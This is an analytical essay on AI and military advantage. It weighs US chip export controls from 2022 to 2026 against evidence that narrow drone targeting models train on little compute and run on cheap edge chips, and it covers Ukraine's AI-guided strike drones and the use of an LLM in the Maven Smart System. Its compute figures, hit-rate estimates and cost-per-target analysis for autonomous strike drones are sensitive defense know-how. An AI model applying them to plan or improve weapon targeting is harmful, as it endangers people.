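# Whether military advantage from AI will come from frontier models or fielded narrow systems, and what chip export controls can affect

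## What the chip controls restrict and the military reason given for them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful computer chips used for artificial intelligence, because it says they would strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Under these export controls, a company must get a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, before shipping a listed chip to a listed country. Analysts disagree about whether the controls affect the AI that matters in war. Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power different military systems need.

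An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first sold for video games. Developers use AI chips both to train models and to run them. During training, the chips process the training data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model on new inputs, such as an image or a question, is called inference. Both training and inference use computing power, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips in a data center for weeks or months, while a small finished model can run on one cheap processor.

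A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Its developers usually train it with a very large amount of compute, and the same model can write software, summarize reports and answer questions about chemistry. A narrow system does one task, such as finding vehicles in video or steering a drone in its last seconds of flight. Many narrow systems run on an edge device, a small computer carried on the drone, vehicle or weapon, and don't need a data center once in use.

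Critics of the controls argue that a country short of the best chips can still field narrow AI weapons in great numbers. Armies already fly drones that recognize and follow targets, using models small enough to run on processors that anyone can buy. In the critics' view, military advantage then depends on factory output, combat data and the skill of the troops, which chip controls don't affect. They conclude that the United States gives up sales and spurs China to build its own chips, while the PLA loses little that it needs.

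Defenders of the controls can accept most of that and still reject the conclusion, because they expect lasting advantage to come from models that can plan operations, find flaws in software, help design weapons and eventually speed up the development of their own successors. Training such models and running many copies at once requires data centers full of restricted chips. If each generation helps to build the next, a rival that starts a year or two behind may never catch up.

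Another argument for the controls concerns present military needs. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes it in *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017 to speed its adoption of AI, but the department's existing computers were unsuited to the work, and it had to buy specialized GPUs in large numbers. Maven's budget eventually passed $250 million a year, and a significant share went to computing infrastructure. Maven is best known for software that finds objects in drone video, which is a narrow task. The example therefore shows that even a military with narrow aims needs data-center chips to develop its systems, though not that it needs the best ones.

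### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from October 7 of that year. It added high-performance chips and the computers that contain them to the US control list and required a license to send either to China. The bureau would review most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. According to CSIS, China had planned to buy American AI chips for the time being and develop its own as soon as possible, and the controls aimed to prevent both.

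A year later the agency revised its work. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it reported that some chips outside the first definition offered nearly the same training capability as the controlled ones, and that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. It extended the license requirement to a wider group of countries through which chips might reach China. It also changed the yardstick. The 2022 measure depended on a count of "operations" per second, and companies had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an operation. The replacement is total processing performance (TPP), which the technical notes to the control list define as follows:

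TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, so it counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length largely cancels that effect. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

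The strictest tier of the 2023 rule covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more whose "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The bureau added this measure so that buyers could not get the same computing power by combining more small chips. A second tier covers weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large systems. Exporters could send these to China after notifying the bureau if the buyer was not military.

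The 2023 rule exempts chips that fall below 4,800 TPP and were not designed or marketed for data centers, which includes most of the small processors that a drone or vehicle can carry. Some older data-center chips also fall outside the thresholds. Nvidia's V100, its leading data-center chip at the end of 2017, has about 2,000 TPP on a large piece of silicon, too little for either tier. A Chinese counterpart to the early Project Maven could run on chips of that class, which the 2023 thresholds do not cover, although separate US rules on sales to military users would still apply.

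In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and capped how many chips some data-center operators could receive. It also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of advanced AI models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. The bureau, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and kept the older chip controls in place. It also warned that supplying data centers that train models for Chinese companies could indicate a prohibited military-intelligence use.

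In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the controls by opening the way for sales to China of the Nvidia H200, which is closely related to the H100 but has more and faster memory. TPP measures arithmetic and ignores memory, so the two chips score alike, at more than three times the threshold of the strictest tier. Washington was therefore prepared to license a chip from the class that the 2023 rule had treated as the gravest concern. The Chinese government then blocked the purchases. The security rationale fits this episode poorly, since the United States offered what it had called a military danger and China turned it down, but the episode may be weak evidence of what the PLA needs, because commercial motives in Washington and a wish in Beijing to protect Chinese chipmakers could explain both decisions. A narrower opening seems to remain. *Commerce Department Releases New Export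 Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm Katten, reports that direct sales to China still face a presumption of denial, apart from a limited case-by-case path for lower-performance chips.

None of these rules clearly covered renting. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could pay to use one in another country. A commenter on the 2022 rule had pointed this out to the bureau, which replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and asked for suggestions. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became top importers of AI chips, and that many of the new data centers there served customers in China. Older official guidance seemed to permit this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier position that a provider of computing capacity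 ships nothing to the user, so the service falls outside the export rules.

The remote-access rule that the bureau released on November 16, 2026 reverses that position. According to National Law Review (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. The same applies to companies headquartered in Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo, and capacity spread over linked data centers counts toward the threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement applies where a third party uses the chips to train or supply models for such a company. Shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand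 and Brazil) now need licenses too, with an exception for American-owned recipients. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals 750 H100s at about 16,000 TPP each, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays from the news site TechCrunch. Dividing the threshold by 16 bits gives a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If the chips reach 40 percent of that peak, a plausible rate for a training run, they perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in thirty days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, which a cluster at the US threshold would take about thirteen months to reach at that rate. A Chinese company may therefore rent enough compute without a license to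 train almost any narrow system, and would run into the limit mainly when it tried to train or serve a model close to the frontier.

### The military reasons in the rule texts

In a press release, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules together as restricting chips "critical for military advantage". The rule texts are more specific, and the reasons in them changed between the two years.

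In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It also mentioned autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It gave equal weight to calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and added the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Some of these uses have little to do with AI models. A laboratory that simulates a nuclear explosion, for example, uses the chips for physics calculations. The bureau did not list frontier models among its reasons, which is unsurprising because it was writing less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

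Before 2022, the United States had a rule that restricted chip sales only to military buyers in China. In the 2023 text of the broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited military-civil fusion, the Chinese state's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. It argued that this policy makes it much harder for the government and exporters to identify sales that will serve only civil ends. Allen, writing for CSIS, says American firms reliably obeyed the ban on military sales, but networks of resellers inside China got the chips to the military anyway. He cites researchers at Georgetown University who read 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. Chips are small and easy to resell, and they work equally well for any owner, so a license condition on the first buyer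 gives little assurance about who will end up with them. The broader rule also affects a great many Chinese companies with no military business.

By October 2023 the emphasis had moved to frontier models. The bureau said it was concerned about chips that can "train frontier AI models that have the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". Its examples include uncrewed combat systems, battlefield awareness and decision making, automatic target recognition, autopiloting, the guidance of hypersonic weapons, and cyber attacks.

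Narrow systems already perform several of these tasks. Automatic target recognition, in which software picks out a tank or a ship in sensor data, is decades older than any frontier model, and so is the autopilot. Engineers build today's versions by training a small model on labeled images or flight data. The 2023 text thus justifies withholding the chips that train the largest models partly by citing uses that do not depend on those models, and it does not explain how a frontier model would improve those uses.

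A critic can read this as an admission that the rule restricts the wrong hardware if target recognition is the danger, because the relevant models train on modest numbers of chips and run on processors that the bureau deliberately exempted. A defender will emphasize the word "potential". Frontier models might one day recognize targets under conditions that defeat a narrow system, or help engineers build better narrow systems faster. Elsewhere in the same document, the bureau claims that advanced models can improve the design and use of advanced weapons. The list also includes uses, especially cyber attacks and battlefield decision making, where general ability plausibly matters more than it does in spotting a vehicle. The wording supports both readings, and choosing between them requires evidence from outside the rule, because the text gives no estimate of how much a frontier model would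 add to any of the listed uses.

A commenter on the 2022 rule argued that Chinese military systems rely mostly on older chips made in China, which US controls would barely affect, and that China could probably produce better ones if it had to, slowly and at great cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that certain "PRC weapons systems may not rely on the most advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips), but said that hypersonic missiles do, as do the supercomputers that China uses to design advanced weapons. This defense covers a few very demanding systems and scientific computing. The bureau did not claim that the AI in an ordinary drone needs restricted chips, and the objection stands on that point. Most defenders of the controls would consider it a success if China could produce better chips only slowly and at great cost.

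The 2026 rule has a broader stated purpose. As quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it is meant to stop some foreign parties from using "advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" against American security and foreign policy. That phrase does not specify a weapon or a type of model, but the rule's target is clearer from an exemption. Data centers may provide Chinese companies with compute above the threshold if it is used only for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. Katten notes that the preamble makes it somewhat uncertain how long this exemption will last. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify. Software that recognizes tanks does not qualify either, but training it would seldom require 750 H100s.

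## How small task-specific models produce military effects on cheap hardware

A drone that steers itself into a vehicle combines automatic target recognition with terminal guidance, software that keeps the drone on course until impact. A small neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples, usually recognizes the target. Some of the most detailed public evidence on how such systems work in combat comes from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the March 2025 CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

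### From labeled images to a strike

In 2022 a group of volunteers, who later formed the Avengers team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defense, gathered footage from cameras along main roads and labeled the Russian vehicles in it. To label an image, a person draws a box around each vehicle and notes its type. During training, a neural network draws its own boxes on each image, and software measures how far they differ from the human ones and adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the difference. This is repeated many times over the full set of images. The Avengers team keeps a separate set of images for testing, with tanks in other colors, under nets or in bushes, because a network can do well on the images it trained on and badly on new ones.

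The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, recognized equipment more accurately than a single large one. Small models also suit a cheap drone, which has little room or battery power for a computer. Engineers can compress them further with quantization, a common method that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, so a network of 44 million parameters takes up about 44 megabytes instead of 175. Compression loses some accuracy, so developers have to test the compressed model again.

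The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a camera and a small computer board for $50 to $100. The set fits most first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through a video link. When the pilot has a truck in view and flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck and the board takes over. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame, another flies the drone toward it, and a small neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. A person picks the target in this system, but ZIR, a competing module about the size of a bar of soap, can also detect infantry, trucks and tanks by itself and lock on from 1 kilometer away.

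Drone pilots told CSIS that their video arrives two to three seconds late. A truck driving at 60 kilometers an hour covers 33 to 50 meters in that time, so the pilot is steering toward a spot the truck has already left. A computer on the drone works with a picture a fraction of a second old and keeps working when jamming cuts the link. Its main limit is often the camera. In a 640-pixel-wide picture taken through a wide-angle lens, a tank 1 kilometer away is two or three pixels across, and a larger network could not recover detail the camera never recorded.

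### The compute for training and flight

Training a detector takes very little compute. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, trained a widely used detector, YOLOv8-large, on *Zhousidun*, a Chinese collection of warship pictures. They made 200 passes over 557 images. Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLOv8, gives a figure of about 165 billion operations for one image of the size they used. Training costs about three times as much per image as inference, because the computer must also work backward through the network to calculate how to change each parameter, and the backward step takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward one. The total is:

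557 images × 200 passes × 165 billion operations × 3 ≈ 5.5 × 10^16 FLOP

Training a frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP or more, nearly two billion times as much as training the detector. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak would train the detector in less than three minutes. Gupta and colleagues used ten Nvidia P100s, a 2016 chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 340, far below the thresholds in the US export rules.

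A real weapons program would need more than this. Developers usually start from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Training the same detector for 500 passes over COCO, a public collection of about 118,000 training images, takes 3 × 10^19 FLOP. Suppose a military then labels a million images of its own, trains on them for 300 passes, and repeats the whole run a thousand times to try different settings and keep up with new camouflage. That would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/600 of a frontier run. A cluster of 750 H100s, the limit in the 2026 remote-access rule, could do all of it in about six days.

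The load on the drone's computer, in operations per second, is the number of operations per image times the number of images per second. At 30 images a second, YOLOv8-large needs about 5 trillion operations a second. The smallest version of the same detector needs 8.7 billion operations per image, or about 0.26 trillion a second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots, is rated at about 20 trillion to 275 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, depending on the model. Real programs reach only part of the rated speed, so the large detector would strain the weakest Orin, while the smallest would use a few percent of its capacity. Even the most powerful Orin has a TPP of only about 1,100, and the 2023 rule does not control it.

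In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) use such figures to argue that compute is a poor guide to which AI is dangerous. They write that Ukraine is deploying models with millions of parameters, at scale, on Jetson Orins roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Their only source is Bondar's study, which gives no parameter counts and mentions the Orin in just one aircraft, a reconnaissance drone called the Vector. The factor of 14 fits the strongest Orin, but the weakest is about 200 times slower than an H200. Correcting these details helps their argument, because Nvidia's cheapest Orin kit sold for about $250 in 2025, so a $50 guidance module must run on something weaker.

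The Hornet, an American-made strike drone that Ukraine began using widely in the spring of 2026, may be another example. Lenta.ru's *В американских дронах нашли чипы из смартфонов* (2026) reports a Russian company's claim that the Hornet does its image recognition on a Qualcomm chip found in most popular smartphones. The company develops drone detectors, so it has an interest in publicizing the threat. Still, a recent phone chip is fast enough to run the object-detection models described above.

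Several analysts agreed early on with the commenter on the 2022 rule who expected little effect on Chinese weapons. Liu's *Tech war* reported in October 2022 that observers thought the thresholds were too advanced to matter to the Chinese army, which lagged well behind the country's civilian industry in its use of chips. A year later, in South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*, Zhou Chenming of the Beijing think tank Yuan Wang said that the PLA's weapons in service ran mostly on 45- and 28-nanometer chips, which were already old designs. Andrei Chang, of the magazine Kanwa Asian Defence, cited China's stockpiles and expected no effect on equipment for two or three years, but he expected trouble later because Chinese chip factories depended on foreign machines. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, said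 the rules would affect whatever was "computing intensive", such as frontier models.

Zhou was describing the electronics of existing weapons, which are weak evidence about weapons with a neural network on board. The Orin is an 8-nanometer chip, several generations newer than the chips in his examples. Huawei had just released a phone with a Chinese 7-nanometer processor, though, so China can make comparable chips. Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation suspected that production was expensive and low-volume. That would matter less for drones than for data centers. Ukraine built about 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, while Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, so an army could equip a very large drone force with a small share of the country's phone chips.

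### A detector for American warships

*Zhousidun* ("Zeus's Shield", the Chinese nickname for the US Navy's Aegis air and missile defense system) is a collection of 608 pictures, mostly of Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, with boxes around the radars and missile launchers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found it in August 2023 on Roboflow, a public website for sharing image data, under an account that appeared to belong to ShanghaiTech University. The labels are unusual because most research on ship detection looks for whole ships. A small drone might wreck a destroyer's radar even though it could not sink the ship.

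Gupta and colleagues tested their detector on 51 pictures held out of training. It scored 0.926 on mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. They then built a computer-generated destroyer at sea and tested the detector on views from many angles, where the score fell to 0.45. The detector found 26 percent of the radars and launchers, although 87 percent of its detections were correct. From nearly overhead, the angle of a satellite, it found 18 percent.

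The training pictures came from news sites, military websites and Google Earth, and their angles and quality differ from what a weapon's camera would record. A drone takes many pictures on its way in, so its chance of detecting a radar at least once is higher than 26 percent, but a detector that misses the radar in one picture tends to miss it in the next for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues doubt that any military would field this detector. They also think a small number of real images could make it powerful, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

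They could not establish who made the collection or why. Its creator might have been a navy computer scientist, a university researcher or a student seeking a defense industry job. Gupta and Reddie, writing two years later, omit these doubts and describe it as a dataset for training a model to target American and allied ships. The collection shows how easily someone can label naval targets from public pictures, but it is weak evidence about what the PLA has built.

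### Hit rates and use in combat

Bondar's best-known figure is that AI guidance raises the share of successful drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It comes from interviews in which several people from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on the numbers. Some of those companies sell the systems. The study cites no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. "Success" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a reasonable distance of the aim point, and a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

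The success rate without guidance is also uncertain. The same study puts it at 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots, and Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal, reports a rise from that range to around 80 percent. If the best crews received the guided drones first, their skill would account for part of the difference. CSIS also reports that one or two guided drones now do what once took eight or nine, but this adds little evidence, because success rates of 12 and 75 percent already imply about eight attempts per success without guidance and between one and two with it.

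Reports from 2026 give more evidence of scale than of accuracy. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defense source who confirmed that Ukraine had used that many in three months. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometers, and its optical system can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes a drone with a more limited function. Its software identifies possible targets, and the operator chooses among them. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a member of Ukraine's Azov corps calls the attacks on Russian supply routes a continuous daily process.

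Outside analysts have counted far fewer strikes than launches. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by drones of the Hornet's class. The blog Events in Ukraine cites Clément Molin, a French analyst who has located more than 1,000 medium-range strikes since the start of the year and counts 159 destroyed vehicles. That is about one vehicle for every six strikes, but nobody can calculate a hit rate from these numbers, because some of the strikes probably had other targets and published videos seldom show drones that crash in fields. The counts do show that AI-guided drones had become an ordinary weapon by mid-2026.

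### The cost of each target destroyed

Gupta and Reddie argue that advantage in a long war between great powers goes increasingly to the side that can destroy expensive equipment with cheap weapons. A small model that makes a cheap drone more likely to hit could then matter more than a far more capable general-purpose model. The basic calculation is:

cost per target destroyed = unit cost / probability of success

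If one drone in five succeeds, an army uses five drones per target on average. The table applies the formula to an FPV drone at an assumed price of $500, with $100 more for a guidance module.

| Case | Cost per drone | Probability of success | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, no guidance | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| Guidance, at the rate CSIS reports | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| Skilled pilot, no guidance | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
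| Guidance, at the rate Kirichenko reports | $600 | 80% | $750 |
| Guidance, after the enemy adapts | $600 | 20% | $3,000 |

Guidance cuts the cost per target by about three quarters on CSIS's figures and by two fifths on Kirichenko's, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the success rate without guidance, which is uncertain. That uncertainty matters less to an army deciding whether to buy, because the module adds 20 percent to the drone's price and pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a fifth, from 15 to 18 percent or from 40 to 48. Ukraine's purchases can therefore make sense even if the interviewees exaggerated greatly.

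The same cost calculation applies to larger drones. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* cites an estimate by Julian Röpke, an analyst at the German newspaper Bild, that a Hornet costs less than €5,000. At that price, ten Hornets would cost less than a truck and cargo worth €50,000, so the attacks would be justified if one drone in ten succeeded.

The formula leaves out the crews, the reconnaissance that finds the target and the drones the enemy destroys before launch. It also assumes each attempt is independent, which is wrong if one jammer can stop every drone sent at the same vehicle. The table's last row shows how quickly the gain disappears when the enemy finds a countermeasure.

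### Where the route breaks

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 meters. A drone that has locked on from 1 kilometer away keeps flying when it enters that zone. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who runs design at a Russian drone center, said in June 2026 that Ukrainian Hornets were unaffected by Russian jamming because they navigate by camera. His remark, reported by Lenta.ru, deserves some weight because he had no reason to exaggerate their abilities. Stronger jammers farther back are harder to overcome because they can cut the video before the pilot has found a target, and a module that needs the pilot to choose a target is then useless. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which jamming cannot affect and which needs no AI.

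A drone that searches alone avoids the problem but introduces some risk. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that the drone may make errors during a 200-kilometer flight and could then endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard describes current capabilities as "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking and terminal guidance.

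Small models also fail when the scene changes. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine in 2022, the Avengers team's roadside footage and the models trained on it lost much of their value, because the new footage came from drones at many heights and angles. Fog, snow and decoys cause similar failures. According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025), people still have to retrain or modify such models for new or complex environments.

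Retraining takes little compute but a lot of relevant footage, and getting that footage may be the PLA's biggest obstacle. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes a weapons expert who says the Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has no comparable footage of American or Taiwanese equipment. Footage from Ukraine would help only with vehicles that American or Taiwanese forces also use. Exercises, spy satellites and simulated images can fill part of the gap. The *Zhousidun* detector scored poorly on new views, which suggests that images from the web can't fill it alone.

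Small numbers also limit the effect of AI-guided drones. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of that year's output. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases, and predicts "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If guided drones hit three or four times as often, equipping half the fleet would multiply total hits by 2 to 2.5. The rest of the increase would have to come from building many more drones. The 10,000 Hornets of mid-2026 correspond to about 40,000 a year, or 2 percent of Ukraine's total drone production in 2024. More complex aircraft are even scarcer. When Ukraine ordered more than 200 reconnaissance drones from the American company Shield AI, the company could build 120 a year.

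### From battlefield use to lasting advantage

Even a very useful weapon may not give its owner a lasting advantage, because the enemy may copy it. CSIS reports that adversaries in this war can copy drone hardware within weeks. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to slow copying. Euromaidan Press reported in May 2026 that Russian forces had captured and taken apart a Hornet but did not have the software that makes it work. But encryption protects only the program it is applied to, and Russian engineers can still train a detector with public tools and their own footage of Ukrainian vehicles.

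Russia seems to be running AI on small commercial computers in its weapons. In August 2026 Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, and said that this may indicate the use of AI. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) relays a New York Times report that investigators found the same type of computer in drones that Russian forces had launched over Zaporizhzhia, probably to test autonomous target selection. Both accounts rely on Ukrainian officials, and finding a computer in wreckage does not show what program it ran. The finds still suggest that edge devices are hard to withhold, because these reached Russia despite US restrictions on electronics that are much broader than those on chips for China.

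Ukraine bought AI-guided drones in 2024, about two years before the apparent Russian tests in the summer of 2026. A lead that long could decide a short war, but it is not permanent, and countermeasures may shorten it. Militarnyi lists small interceptor drones among the better defenses against the Hornet, which suggests that Russia can respond without matching the AI.

Even when both sides have the technology, it can favor one of them. If both can destroy a target for $800, the side with the more expensive targets loses more. Gupta and Reddie think this is a particular danger for the United States, which has spent heavily on aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and missile defenses. The side with more factories also gains, because it can replace more of the weapons it loses in failed attempts. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and many of their parts, and CSIS notes that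 China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. The critics therefore have a stronger case about manufacturing than about small models, which almost any army can train.

Adapting quickly may be a more lasting advantage than having any one model. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of $500 listening stations, recognizes drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone or missile appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings for training, then update every station remotely. An army that always updates its models faster than its enemy does keeps a lead, even though each model soon goes out of date. This takes recordings, engineers and close contact with the troops, but very little compute unless frontier models come to do much of the engineering.

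Observers also disagree about how much this changes the course of a war. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told the BBC, as Teslova reports, that Ukraine's drones were pushing Russian supplies farther from the front and that the war was "not a stalemate". A commentator cited by Events in Ukraine welcomes the attacks on supply routes but fears they will mean little unless Ukrainian troops can advance.

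The lessons from Ukraine may not carry over to a war between China and the United States. Although the Hornet has the range to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, it mostly flies low along roads until it detects a vehicle. Warships don't follow roads, and they carry guns and missiles to shoot drones down. Ukraine's experience is a better guide to fighting on Taiwan's beaches and roads than to the naval battle that would probably come first.

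## What large language models add to targeting and command

Before a missile strike, a headquarters has to find possible targets, decide which ones matter, choose a weapon for each and check that the strike is lawful. This work is largely reading, comparing and writing, and large language models (LLMs) are good at all three. An LLM is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word, and most frontier models are LLMs. Some of the best public evidence on what they add in war comes from the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to plan strikes in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

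Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is the main builder of the system, which grew out of Project Maven's work on drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 by May 2026.

### Inside the Maven Smart System

In 2024 the system drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. These sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, often in incompatible formats. Analysts used to consult several separate systems and sometimes carried printouts between them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that one system now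 does what eight or nine did before. Combining the sources on one map is mostly ordinary software engineering.

Narrow computer-vision models search the images and video. They work like the detectors on Ukrainian drones, but they draw boxes around vehicles on the screen of an analyst, who can confirm or correct the labels. Analysts need this help because there are too many images to review alone. Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites take in a single day.

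The system then compares these detections with other intelligence, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's target databases. When a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software also considers weapon stocks and how each weapon performed against similar targets, according to a Guardian report cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Such a ranking requires accurate data about one's own forces but little general knowledge of the world.

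A user types a question in ordinary language, and the software passes it to the LLM along with relevant reports and detections. The LLM then writes an answer. It can also draft a course of action, which is a plan for which units should do what and in which order. Palantir's documents, which CSIS reviewed, describe tools for questioning uploaded documents, building AI assistants, and working out which intelligence the United States may share with an ally. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said that LLMs can find patterns across time in thousands of detections from the vision models. From late 2024 the LLM in the system was Claude, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic.

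It is unclear how much of the targeting Claude did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on, because the parts of the targeting system that combine data and assess damage predate LLMs, and Claude helps the other parts work together but does not recommend targets itself. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) likewise says it is a mistake to see Claude as the main driver of American targeting. The Washington Post's report, as relayed in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), seems to give Claude a larger role. It cites two unnamed sources who said that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

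The Post's sources described the combined system, so these accounts are compatible if the older software produced the coordinates. But TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that people familiar with the work told the BBC that analysts gave Claude and other LLMs material from satellite images and drone video. According to these people, the models helped identify potential targets and write one-page reports for superiors. Claude was therefore probably more than a convenient way to search, at least for some users.

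### Four estimates of the gain

Several people close to the system have given numerical estimates of its effect. CSIS relays two of the estimates below. The others come from the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Economist, and from Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, citing a CBS interview.

| Origin of the estimate | Comparison | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
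| Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps | Planning an operation the size of the Iraq War with one-tenth of the staff | 10 times |
| Anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Targeting speed: tenfold from computer vision, a further fivefold from LLMs | 50 times, if the gains multiply |
| Study of the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, 2023–2024 | About 20 people matching a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq War | 100 times |
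| Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer | Planning 1,000 strikes in a day: one person for four hours, where 50 people once needed two weeks | About 1,000 times, with 40-hour weeks |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100, partly because they measure different things. Most also come from people with a stake in the answer. Sankar's company sells the system, O'Callaghan helped create it, and the anonymous official's agency was responsible for its vision models.

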